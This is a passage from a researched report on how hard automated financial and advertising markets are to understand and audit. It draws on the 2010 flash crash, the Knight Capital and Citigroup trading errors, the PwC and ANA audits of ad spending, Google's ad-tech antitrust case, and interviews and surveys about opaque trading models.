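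They also argue that VPIN mostly repeats information available from simpler measures. It rises mechanically with trading volume and price swings, and big price swings tend to be followed by more. An ordinary index of expected share volatility, compared with its recent average, gave a stronger signal earlier that afternoon.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reject all this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, a reply with the same title, and accuse their critics of attacking a method they do not advocate. Much of the dispute concerns whether a buyer or a seller started each trade, which Easley and his co-authors estimated from price changes. Andersen and Bondarenko report that accurate labels reverse the result. The exchange had such labels, and the transaction records that Kirilenko and his co-authors used contain them. The critics' case seems stronger, because they tested VPIN against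 simple alternatives and because a warning signal devised after a crash should at least stand out on the day of that crash.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, written while Sarao was fighting extradition, says there were still only theories about the crash's cause. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

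Sarao's plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. His orders could have contributed by making the order book look more lopsided than it was. The exchange broadcasts the quantities on offer at ten price levels on either side of the last trade, but not who is offering them, so a program reading the book could not distinguish one man's false orders from genuine selling by many people. But Sarao also spoofed on other days without a crash, and the mutual fund's sale was real and very large.

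The case also shows a gap in the best evidence on who did what. Kirilenko and his co-authors used records of completed trades only. A spoofer's most important orders are never executed, so even a complete list of transactions that identified every account would not include them.

### The crash replayed in a simulation

Researchers can use an artificial market to test how a different selling program might have changed the events of 6 May 2010. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) describes such a market, built at Imperial College London. Its simulated traders follow fixed rules and trade through a realistic order book, which advances in steps of a tenth of a second. The researchers tuned the model until its prices had statistical properties similar to those of the E-mini. They then added a seller that copied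 the mutual fund's program, and a crash followed.

The study varied three conditions: the seller's share of volume (9% in the real event), the limit on how many contracts market makers would hold, and how often *fundamental traders* traded. The size of the crash had no simple relationship with the first two, but it was consistently smaller when fundamental traders traded more often. These traders buy when the price falls below what they think the asset is worth, so they are the buyers who were missing at 2:45.

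The results are evidence against two seemingly obvious remedies, slower selling and market makers with more capacity, or at least against assuming that more of either is always better. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the crash, because the model is built so that the large sale sets it off. The model also has only one asset on one exchange, so it cannot be used to test whether broken links between markets made the fall worse.

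### Knight Capital, and how to recognise a faulty part

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker, lost more than $460 million because of its own software. Its router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight no longer used. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* traces the trouble to 2005, when Knight moved a section of the router's code. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors, but left the old version on one server. On that server, the new type of order activated the old function, which could not tell when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

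Knight was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or about 19,000 per order. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. A group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with a rival.

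Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Knight's risk monitor did not stop the orders either. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the monitor was not connected to the system that sent the orders, so they kept going out while technicians searched for the fault.

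Knight's loss was a *component failure*, in which one part did not do what its owners intended. The flash crash looks more like an *interaction failure*, in which each part follows its instructions and the harm comes from how the parts respond to one another. An investigator can tell them apart by imagining the suspect program running in a market that does not react to it. Knight's router would still have sent millions of orders. In a market where others steadily traded 6,000 contracts a minute, the mutual fund's program would have sold fewer than 600 a minute for about two hours, and a test of that kind would have shown nothing alarming.

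The distinction is not entirely clear. A program that sells billions of dollars' worth of futures without regard to price is badly designed and could fairly be called faulty. But its owner could have found the fault only by asking how other traders would respond to its sales, whereas Knight could have found its fault by checking its own servers.

Speed made Knight's error expensive but did not cause it. The same bug in a program that sent one order an hour would have produced only a few puzzling trades before somebody noticed.

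### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later a more ordinary fault, a typing error, hit European shares. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the error created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times as large. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a selling algorithm.

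Better Regulation reports that poor design allowed the trader to override pop-up warnings about the amount. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. *Citigroup Fined £61.6M over Algorithmic Trading Mistake Worth £1.4B* (Chmiel, 2024) reports that several share indices fell briefly.

The algorithm followed its instructions to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which is the main reason less than 1% of the $189 billion reached the market. If it had sold as fast as it found buyers, as Knight's router did, a person might not have been able to cancel in time. The faulty part was the control between the trader and the algorithm, which blocked more than half of the mistaken order but let through the remaining $189 billion, from a desk that had meant to sell $58 million. A warning that the user can dismiss is also a weak safeguard,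 because people who see many warnings learn to click through them.

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised on the case, this was the FCA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* identifies the Knight case as the SEC's first under its market access rule.

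Enforcement cases of this kind are good evidence about one firm, because investigators see its code, messages and settings, and the firm usually agrees to the findings as part of a settlement. Such cases are weaker evidence about the market, since the regulators could prove that Citigroup lacked proper controls without working out how much of the fall in the indices came from its sales and how much from other programs that sold in response.

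### Twelve minutes without a cause

The market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, had a crisis on 15 October 2014, when prices rose sharply. The market was worth $12.7 trillion at the time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), and it is a benchmark for much of the world's finance. A bond's *yield* is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.

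At 8:30 that morning, the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures, and yields fell. *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, officials who took part in the investigation, describes a sharp price move that began at 9:33 and reversed within 12 minutes, with no apparent news to explain it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the yield on ten-year bonds moved within a 37-basis-point range that day but ended only 6 basis points below where it had opened.

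Five agencies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and both market regulators, investigated with access to non-public records from the bond and bond futures markets. Their *Joint Staff Report* (2015) found no clear single cause. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the conditions the agencies thought had contributed: changes in investors' positions and their view of global risks, fewer offers in the order books, and shifts in the flow of orders and the supply of liquidity.

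None of these is a faulty part, so the programs' reactions to one another may well have produced the round trip. But a failure to find a broken component is weak evidence that every component worked, and the investigators had nothing like the mutual fund's order on which to base an explanation. Their records were also limited because, as Kirilenko and his co-authors point out, the agencies sorted accounts by the type of organisation that owned them. That can show whether a bank or a specialist trading firm was selling but, as with the London messages, not which of its programs was doing so.

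The 2010 report may be clear partly by luck, because one order was so much larger than the rest that it made an obvious starting point. Researchers still disagree about how much that order explains. Without such a large order, the CFTC and the SEC might also have ended with a list of contributing conditions.

### How long it took to find out

| Event | How long the trouble lasted | Time until official findings |
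|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 13-minute fall in the E-mini | Nearly 5 months |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Over 14 months |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | 12 minutes | Nearly 9 months |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Part of a morning | 2 years |

The Knight and Citigroup figures overstate the difficulty, because an enforcement case also involves lawyers, negotiations and a decision on the penalty. Staff at both firms identified the immediate problem quickly enough to stop it the same day. In the other two cases, the delay came mainly from reconstructing what happened. That work continued after the official reports appeared, and Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, called even the Treasury report preliminary.

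Regulators had a first account of the flash crash within twelve days. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the 151-page report drew on trades in over 19 billion shares and on the best bid and offer on every exchange for more than 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. By then, exchanges had proposed pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far. The final report followed on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

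The SEC later ordered the industry to build a single audit trail for US shares and options, so that investigators would not have to merge the exchanges' separate records again. That trail does not cover futures, where the flash crash began.

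## Audits and court records of online advertising auctions

Companies that advertise online gradually lost track of where their money went. The auctions kept running and advertisements kept appearing, with no sudden breakdown like the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. The advertisers' trade bodies had suspected the problem for years. According to the trade publication Digiday, the World Federation of Advertisers estimated in 2014 that publishers received only 40 cents of each dollar spent through automated auctions, and a US study in 2017 put the figure at 42 cents. In 2018 ISBA, which represents British advertisers, set out to trace actual payments from end to end, and it hired the accounting firm PwC to do so.

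### One pound, and the 15p nobody could find

ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) gives the results ("programmatic" is the industry's word for advertising that software buys and sells). On average, £1 of an advertiser's money went to these recipients:

| Recipient | Share of £1 |
|---|---|
| Advertising agency | 7p |
| Demand-side platform, which bids for the advertiser | 8p |
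| Other technology on the buying side, such as data and checks on where advertisements appear | 10p |
| Unknown | 15p |
| Supply-side platform, which sells for the publisher | 8p |
| Other technology on the selling side | 1p |
| Publisher | 51p |

The unexplained 15p disappeared between the two platforms. For each sale, the demand-side platform records the winning bid, and the supply-side platform records the money it received for the slot. The two amounts should agree, but often they did not, and PwC could not say why. The gap might contain fees missing from the data, price cuts a platform made after the auction, currency conversions, or the margin of a company that bought the slot and resold it. Some of it might come from PwC's estimates where data were missing.

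The gap ranged from nothing to 86% of spending, depending on the supply chain, and tended to be larger where the platforms' visible fees were smaller. Some platforms may have charged a low fee openly and taken more out of sight, but arithmetic could also produce part of this pattern. A supply-side platform usually takes a percentage of the money that reaches it, so when more money disappears on the way, its fee becomes a smaller share of what the advertiser spent.

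The 51p figure is also less reliable than it looks, because PwC gave every supply chain equal weight. A route that carried few advertisements counted as much as a busy one. The 12 publishers in the study each received between 49p and 67p, with a simple average of 58p.

### Why PwC could trace only 12%

PwC's study covered 15 large advertisers, including Tesco, Unilever and HSBC, and 12 publishers, including The Guardian and News UK. Between 1 January and 20 March 2020 the advertisers bought 267 million *impressions*, or single showings of an advertisement, from these publishers. PwC could match only 31 million of them, about 12%, from advertiser to publisher. The 12 publishers accounted for 19% of the advertisers' impressions, so PwC traced roughly 2% of all the impressions the advertisers bought. On average, each advertiser's advertisements appeared on 40,524 websites.

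Part of the difficulty was complexity that nobody had designed. It resulted from each company picking its own agencies and platforms, probably for sensible reasons. PwC found 290 different chains between the 15 advertisers and the 12 publishers. Only 180 advertiser-publisher pairs are possible, so some pairs must have traded through more than one route.

Missing or unusable records were another problem. Some companies stored a record of every impression, while others stored only totals. Demand-side platforms kept details that the selling side did not, which made it hard to match impressions across the two sets of records. Date formats also differed. One system wrote the time as a 13-digit number and another wrote "11.01.20", which could mean January or November. Amounts of money had between two and nineteen decimal places, and two are too few when an impression can cost a fraction of a penny.

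As many as four companies had to approve the release of a single set of data, and the study took nine months longer than planned. Many publishers had a contractual right to audit their supply-side platforms but rarely used it.

Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, argues in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the difficulty of getting data and the poor quality of the data matter more than the missing 15%, which got most of the press coverage. He has a good case, because PwC could measure the gap in the impressions it matched but not in the other 88%. PwC expected the rest of the market to look worse, since the companies it studied were prominent volunteers and the advertisers' agencies worked under contracts that disclosed what the advertising cost.

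### A better result from better records

ISBA and PwC published a second study in January 2023. The trade publication Mi3 reports that the unexplained share had fallen from 15% to 3%, and attributes the fall to more standardised data, easier access to impression-level records and clearer contracts. McCarthy (2023) reports in *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail* that publishers' share had risen by 8 percentage points.

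None of these improvements required slower auctions or fewer intermediaries. Much of the opacity therefore came from poor bookkeeping, which companies could fix once their customers insisted.

It is harder to tell whether anyone had stopped taking hidden money. Better records can shrink an unexplained gap just by identifying fees that companies were already charging. Publishers' share rose by 8 points, which suggests that some money did move. But PwC's weighting method made about as large a difference in 2020, and the second study had a partly different group of advertisers.

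Critics cited by Mi3 noted that the industry still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end. This appears worse than the 2020 figure of 88%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Hickman (2023), in *‘Unknown delta’ discovered as programmatic supply chain transparency improves*, blames "walled gardens", the large platforms that share little of their data. The improvement in transparency applied only to well-known publishers.

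### American figures since 2023

A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, covered 21 advertisers that had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions. Of each dollar that entered a demand-side platform, 36 cents effectively reached a consumer. Platform fees and other transaction costs took 29 cents. The other 35 cents bought advertisements that nobody could see, that bots had loaded, that the measuring software could not assess, or that ran on sites which exist mainly to carry advertising.

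The ANA's 36 cents and ISBA's 51p measure different things. ISBA measured the money that reached the publisher, whether or not the advertisement was any use, and it counted agency fees as a cost, which the ANA left out. On the ANA's figures, sellers received 71 cents of each dollar.

The ANA now repeats the exercise every quarter. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that the share of spending that bought worthwhile impressions rose to 43.9% in 2024, then fell to 36.3% by the end of 2025. The share reached a record 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026, when transaction costs took 27.2% of spending (ANA (2026)). The largest loss after those costs was impressions that the software could not measure, so nobody could tell whether they had been visible on a screen.

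These figures need some caution. The number of advertisers supplying data rose from 23 to 66 in the year to early 2026, so part of any change may come from who took part. The ANA also splits participants into a better and a worse half and emphasizes the gap between them, but it sorts them by the same measure it then compares. In the first quarter of 2026 the better half paid less per thousand impressions ($5.45 against $7.40), and the ANA concluded that pursuing quality lowers prices, but in the next quarter the better half paid more ($7.90 against $6.55). The ANA's partner in the project, Fiducia, supplies the record-matching technology, so it has an interest in advertisers wanting more of it. When ANA (2025) put worldwide losses at $26.8 billion a year, it had data from only 21 advertisers that quarter.

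A better measure of legibility in the same benchmark is how often suppliers agree to give advertisers impression-level records of their own purchases. By early 2026, 86 advertisers had asked for these records, and the suppliers had agreed in 66 cases.

### An audience of machines

Bots and other fake visitors accounted for 0.1% of spending in the ANA's latest benchmark. That figure includes only the fraud that detection software caught, among large advertisers that check for it, so undetected bots are counted as human visitors.

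According to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in 2018, Aleksandr Zhukov and his partners ran an advertising fraud, beginning in 2014, on more than 1,900 servers rented in commercial data centres in Dallas and elsewhere. They created fake web pages, passed them off as belonging to more than 5,000 real sites, and sold the advertising space on them. The servers also simulated readers by moving a fake mouse, scrolling down the page, stopping videos midway and appearing to be logged in to Facebook. The group leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them under false details so that the servers looked like home computers. Advertisers' software bid for this audience as it would for any other, so programs were selling the advertisements, buying them and viewing them.

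A jury in New York convicted Zhukov in 2021, and he received a ten-year sentence. Prosecutors said businesses had paid more than $7 million for advertisements that no person saw. White Ops, a security company that sold bot detection, had exposed the operation in December 2016 under the name Methbot and estimated that it made $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate it would have made $7 million in about two days, but the scheme ran for two years. The prosecutors' figure is a minimum, while White Ops had multiplied an estimated number of advertisements by a typical price. The true sum may lie between the two, but the difference is a good reason to distrust large round estimates of advertising fraud.

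PwC's method would not have exposed Zhukov. The buyer's and seller's records could match because an advertisement had been sent at that time and price, though to a fake reader. The platforms in between had little reason to check, since they earned the same fees on fake impressions as on real ones. The industry has since introduced public files in which publishers list who may sell their ad space, which makes it harder to impersonate a publisher.

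### Auctions with rules the bidders could not see

The tangled chains and missing records could have arisen without anyone wanting to confuse advertisers, but Google profited from what others could not see in the auctions it ran. It owned AdWords (now Google Ads), through which advertisers bid; AdX, the leading exchange; and DFP, the *ad server* that many large publishers used to choose which advertisement filled each slot. In a 2016 email that became public in the litigation, a Google manager compared this arrangement to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

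The email came to light through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. Discovery can reveal intentions and secret rules that an audit of payments cannot.

A practice known as Last Look let AdX see rival bids in advance. When a publisher used header bidding, the best offer from the other exchanges went to DFP, which gave AdX that amount as the price to beat. If the best outside offer was $4, an AdX buyer who valued the slot at $6 could take it for barely more than $4. The other exchanges had to bid without knowing anyone else's price, and they tended to win only the slots for which no AdX buyer would beat their offer. Google ended Last Look in 2019 and at the same time introduced Unified Pricing Rules. These stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals, which had been one of publishers' few defences.

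Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, was harder to detect. AdX then ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two AdWords advertisers would pay $10 and $9 for a slot, and an outside buyer bids $6. With all three bids, the price is $9. According to the complaint that Texas and other states brought against Google, AdWords held back the $9 bid, so the publisher received only $6. AdWords still charged the winning advertiser $9 and put the $3 difference into a pool. If its best bid in another auction was $5 against an outside bid of $7, AdWords could bid more than $7, win at $7, and pay the extra $2 from the pool, taking the slot from the outside buyer with money withheld from the first publisher.

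The exchange's own records of both auctions would look correct, since the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. But the bid that mattered never entered the auction, so even a complete AdX log would omit it, much as ordinary stock-market data omit the losers of a race.

The Wall Street Journal reported on Google's Bernanke program in 2021, after the company filed a court document without redacting it properly. According to the Journal, Google had expected the program to bring in $230 million in 2013, and acknowledged in the filing that publishers did not know the details. Google denied that the program was improper.

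The states also describe hidden *reserve prices*, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. In a second-price auction, buyers can safely bid what a slot is worth to them, because somebody else's bid sets the price. According to the complaint, AdX began setting a separate reserve for each buyer in 2015, based on that buyer's past bids, and did not announce this until 2016. A buyer who regularly bid $10 and paid $6 might now face a reserve of $9, and pay $9. Most of the extra money went to publishers, but AdX kept about a fifth of each sale, so Google gained too. Buyers who did not know about the new reserves could not respond by lowering their bids, so they went on revealing how much more they would pay.

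The evidence is stronger for some of these practices than for others. The details of Bernanke and the reserve prices come largely from the states' allegations, which Google disputes. A federal court examined Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules at trial and found that they harmed competition.

### The rulings in Virginia and Brussels

On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges (EconoTimes, *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, 2026). She also found that it had unlawfully tied the two products together. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google's policies led it to overcharge publishers and gave it full control over how they priced their ad space. Brinkema also criticised Google for letting employees' chat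 messages delete automatically when it had a duty to keep them, so some records of this market were lost by choice and the court could not recover them.

In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. The Commission found, among other things, that Google's ad server for publishers, DFP, had sent the value of the best rival bid in advance to Google's ad exchange, AdX.

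Google had ended Last Look six years before these decisions and introduced Bernanke twelve years before. Discovery also covers only companies that somebody has sued. It has produced detailed evidence about Google but almost none about the smaller platforms, so it cannot explain the 15% of ad spending that PwC could not trace.

### What Google has to change

Brinkema announced the remedies on 2 September 2026. The Department of Justice had asked her to make Google sell AdX and publish DFP's "final auction logic", the code that picks the winning advertisement. A Google witness warned that publishing it could be too complex and might disrupt publishers' business, PYMNTS reports. In its brief after the trial, Google offered instead to give publishers data on how the logic behaved.

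*DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Brinkema refused to order the sale of AdX or the publication of the code. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed".

Google instead has to open its systems to competitors. It must send real-time bids from AdX to rival ad servers and make both AdX and DFP work with Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also agreed to stop AdWords from bidding in a discriminatory way and to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government wanted 15. Montoya notes that the data-sharing and interoperability requirements do not cover DV360, Google's buying tool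 for big advertisers.

The two sides had 30 days to propose a joint final judgment, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government might challenge the refusal to break Google up. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, unlike the US court, has said that only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct.

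The dispute over the auction code matters for legibility because outsiders with the code could feed in invented bids and see how changing one would affect the result. Data on past auctions let publishers reconstruct only what did happen, to the extent the data cover it. A written description requires them to trust Google. The description "AdX runs a second-price auction" was accurate even while, according to the states, AdWords was withholding bids.

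Publishing DFP's code would not have exposed that practice either, because the bids disappeared in a different Google product. Only someone who could see inside all the products at once could have found it. Rijo (2026), in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*, quotes Jason Kint, who represents publishers, as arguing that Google valued auction data more than advertising revenue. If he is right, Google has a strong incentive to disclose as little as the order allows. Google has offered the monitor access to its data, technology and employees. Publishers and advertisers will not have that access, so they will have to rely on what the monitor finds.

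## Interviews and surveys of the people who run the systems

Trading records and court documents show what programs did. The people who designed those programs may be able to explain why, and to say whether rivals' programs responded as they expected. Sociologists have interviewed several hundred people who work in automated trading, and UK regulators have surveyed financial firms about the AI they use.

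### Opponents known only by their effects

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, based his 2021 book on high-frequency trading on more than 300 interviews, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. He spoke to high-frequency traders, technology suppliers, exchange executives and regulators, among others.

For an earlier study he interviewed 54 high-frequency traders about their *signals*, the patterns in market data that help a program predict the next price move. They usually kept the details of their "secret sauce" to themselves, and he did not press them, but many discussed common practices. One signal is a price change in a related future, such as the S&P 500 contract. Another is an order book in which buyers are bidding for far more shares than sellers are offering, which suggests the price is about to rise. Programs also react to price moves in the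 same share on another exchange, or in similar shares.

Orders are anonymous, so none of these signals shows who else is trading. A designer cannot write a program to beat a particular rival, only one that copes with how rivals' programs tend to affect the order book.

In an essay for Berfrois, MacKenzie explains that market makers want to be near the front of the queue of orders at each price, because they earn nothing until their orders trade. Being at the back is also dangerous. Suppose bids for 5,000 shares are waiting at $31.50 and one firm's bid for 100 is last. The firm buys only if the other 4,900 have traded or been cancelled, and by then the price is probably about to fall. The designer of the firm's trading program therefore has to think about how quickly other programs will cancel their orders.

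The designer also has to think about spoofers like Sarao. A program can ignore orders that look likely to be cancelled, but a spoofer who expects that can make the false orders look more ordinary.

These traders evidently understand a good deal about how programs interact, but mostly over the next few orders, where the knowledge earns money. A firm has less to gain from working out how thousands of programs would behave together in a crisis, and it lacks the data to do so, because it cannot see its rivals' code or tell which orders are theirs.

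MacKenzie, with Koray Caliskan and Charlotte Rommerskirchen, also interviewed people in the advertising industry about header bidding. Engineers there faced a further difficulty because part of the contest ran inside Google's software. An engineer at a rival exchange could explain every step of that exchange's bidding and still not know about Google's Project Bernanke.

### Models that their builders cannot explain

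The traders MacKenzie interviewed generally knew what their programs were reacting to, even if they would not tell him. Firms that train neural networks may not know what theirs are reacting to. A neural network learns a rule from past data and stores it as a large set of numbers, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. Christian Borch's 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding* studies firms whose models generate the trading strategy themselves. The University of Copenhagen, where Borch is a professor, describes these systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

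Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. They use the term "critical model uncertainty" for the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions. Firms take on this uncertainty when they adopt a model to reduce their uncertainty about the market.

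When a model starts losing money, staff can check whether a rule written by a person still holds, for example whether share prices still follow futures prices. If the model is a neural network, they may be unable to tell whether it has had a run of bad luck or a pattern it relied on has disappeared.

Some firms respond by keeping their models simple. Hansen's *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020) reports that the specialists who build trading models use Ockham's razor, the principle of adding nothing unnecessary, to keep some control over them. Simplicity also helps commercially, because a complicated model can easily *overfit*, which means fitting accidents in past data that will not recur. But it may harm the market. In the model of crowded strategies that Johnson and his co-authors built, simple programs are the most likely to do the same thing at once.

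Other firms keep the network and try to understand it. Borch and Min, in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one firm's efforts to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. Tung, in *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, describes the firm as a high-frequency trader that the researchers followed over time. Its staff partly described the system in human terms and partly adapted their own thinking to the machine. This may well have helped them work with it, but an account of what a network "thinks" is hard to test, and people can find it convincing without being able to predict what the network will do next. The evidence also comes from a single firm that was willing to let sociologists study it.

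### Limits, monitoring and switching off

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), sets out an approach in which a firm can use a model it cannot explain if it restricts what the model can do. The FMSB is an industry body, and the review draws on discussions with its own members. The FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to reach practical limits, and recommends that firms put more effort into monitoring what the models produce.

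Firms limit the price and size of each order and the total position. Ordinary code outside the model enforces these limits before an order reaches the market. If the maximum order is 500 shares, the code rejects an order for 50,000, whatever led the model to produce it.

According to FMSB, AI most often provides one input to a trading system, such as a forecast of price or volume, and conventional software determines how to use it. Staff may not know which data produced a forecast, but they can compare it with what happened.

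That comparison is less informative when the firm's own trades move the price. Suppose a model predicts a rise, and the firm buys so much that the price goes up. The forecast looks accurate until the firm sells and pushes the price back down. The FMSB review describes a similar loop in a hypothetical case involving agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more. In that case, an agent treats price moves caused by its own orders as signals and trades faster in response.

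In the same case, two dealers independently use such agents to make markets in the same corporate bonds. If the agents are similar, both may withdraw their offers at once, and the price may jump. FMSB replies that any highly automated system has this problem, as do human traders on a smaller scale, and that firms' existing validation, monitoring and testing address it. This is the least convincing part of the review, because each dealer can test its own agent, but not against the other dealer's. The limits would not help much either, because they stop a program from trading too much, not from withdrawing.

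Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm to argue that automated markets have the tight coupling and complex interactions that Perrow thought would lead to accidents. They also consider what trading firms could learn from high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carriers, whose crews treat small anomalies as warnings of something worse. Knight Capital, whose staff did not act on 97 automated emails, could have benefited from the same practice.

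Min and Borch find that practices that make one firm safer can, in some conditions, make the market less stable. A firm that stops its program at the first sign of trouble also withdraws its offers to trade.

Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 contracts at every price level, so each level can absorb 1,000. Someone then tries to sell 3,000 contracts regardless of price. If all ten firms keep bidding, they buy all 3,000 within three levels. But suppose five firms have set their programs to stop after two levels and the other five after three. The first two levels absorb 2,000 contracts, the third absorbs only 500, and the last 500 have no buyer at any price. Every program has done what its owner wanted, and each owner could give a good explanation of why its own program stopped.

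### What firms tell regulators

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed AI in UK finance four times since 2019. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 46% of firms said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, while 34% said they had a complete one. About 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* reports that the survey had 118 responses, mostly from banks, so it is weak evidence about specialist high-frequency firms.

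The newest edition is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Only about two of those 105 firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades.

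The 2% figures in the two editions are not comparable, because the earlier one is a share of AI uses and the later one a share of firms. When FMSB concludes that no trading system is fully autonomous, it means that people supervise the system and can intervene. A supervised program may still send thousands of orders that nobody has individually approved, so machines can dominate a market even if every firm in it truthfully reports having no autonomous AI.

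Part of the gap in understanding comes from firms buying AI instead of building it. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, though the regulators warn that the two surveys are not fully comparable. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as an obstacle to using outside systems. A trading firm that cannot explain a network it built can still retrain it or change its data, but a firm that bought its system may have to ask the supplier, which may have little reason to disclose much.

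Monitoring is also less common than one would expect from the arguments for relying on it. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half periodic reviews. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a separate FCA paper that month found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

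The FMSB review is more reassuring about existing controls. But in the month it appeared, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that firms had told the Bank of England their validation and human approval methods were under strain. The two accounts may be compatible, because trading desks have had automatic order limits for years, while the strain came from generative and agentic systems moving into firms' core processes.

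All these answers are self-reported. The 2026 survey was voluntary; *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) urges firms to respond. Keen users of AI may have been more likely to answer, and firms with poor controls less likely. Firms also have a reason to sound careful when their regulator is asking.

Official statements can rest on the same self-reports. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She cited the FMSB review, so she was repeating the industry's own description. The traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) doubt that agents will replace them soon, partly because an agent might go rogue. They may be right, but concern for their own jobs could bias their view.

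### Whether human traders understood any better

One response is that nobody on the old trading floors understood the whole market either. A sociological article in The Conversation compares the programs in the 2010 flash crash to a human crowd. No trader or programmer planned the crash, but sociologists have long known that large groups of people can produce results none of them intended.

This seems right for the market-wide pattern. Machines have made trading easier to study in one respect, since researchers can use an exchange's time-stamped messages to reconstruct a race lasting a few microseconds, while floor trading left no comparable record.

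The comparison is weaker for individual decisions. Traders on a floor could see who was selling and judge how worried that person looked, but an anonymous order book removes those clues. Floor traders also had time to notice a panic and decide whether to join it. Above all, a person who sold could usually give a reason. It might be wrong, because people invent reasons afterwards, but a colleague could question it. The designers MacKenzie interviewed were in a similar position, since they knew what their programs responded to. A firm running a neural network may be unable to give even an unreliable reason for a particular trade.

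This comparison draws on separate sources because there are no matching interviews in which floor traders answered the same questions as the designers. Floor traders may have explained their own decisions less well than they believed, but an investigator who asked one of them why he sold could check his answer against the trading record.

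## Simulations of algorithms that learn to price and trade

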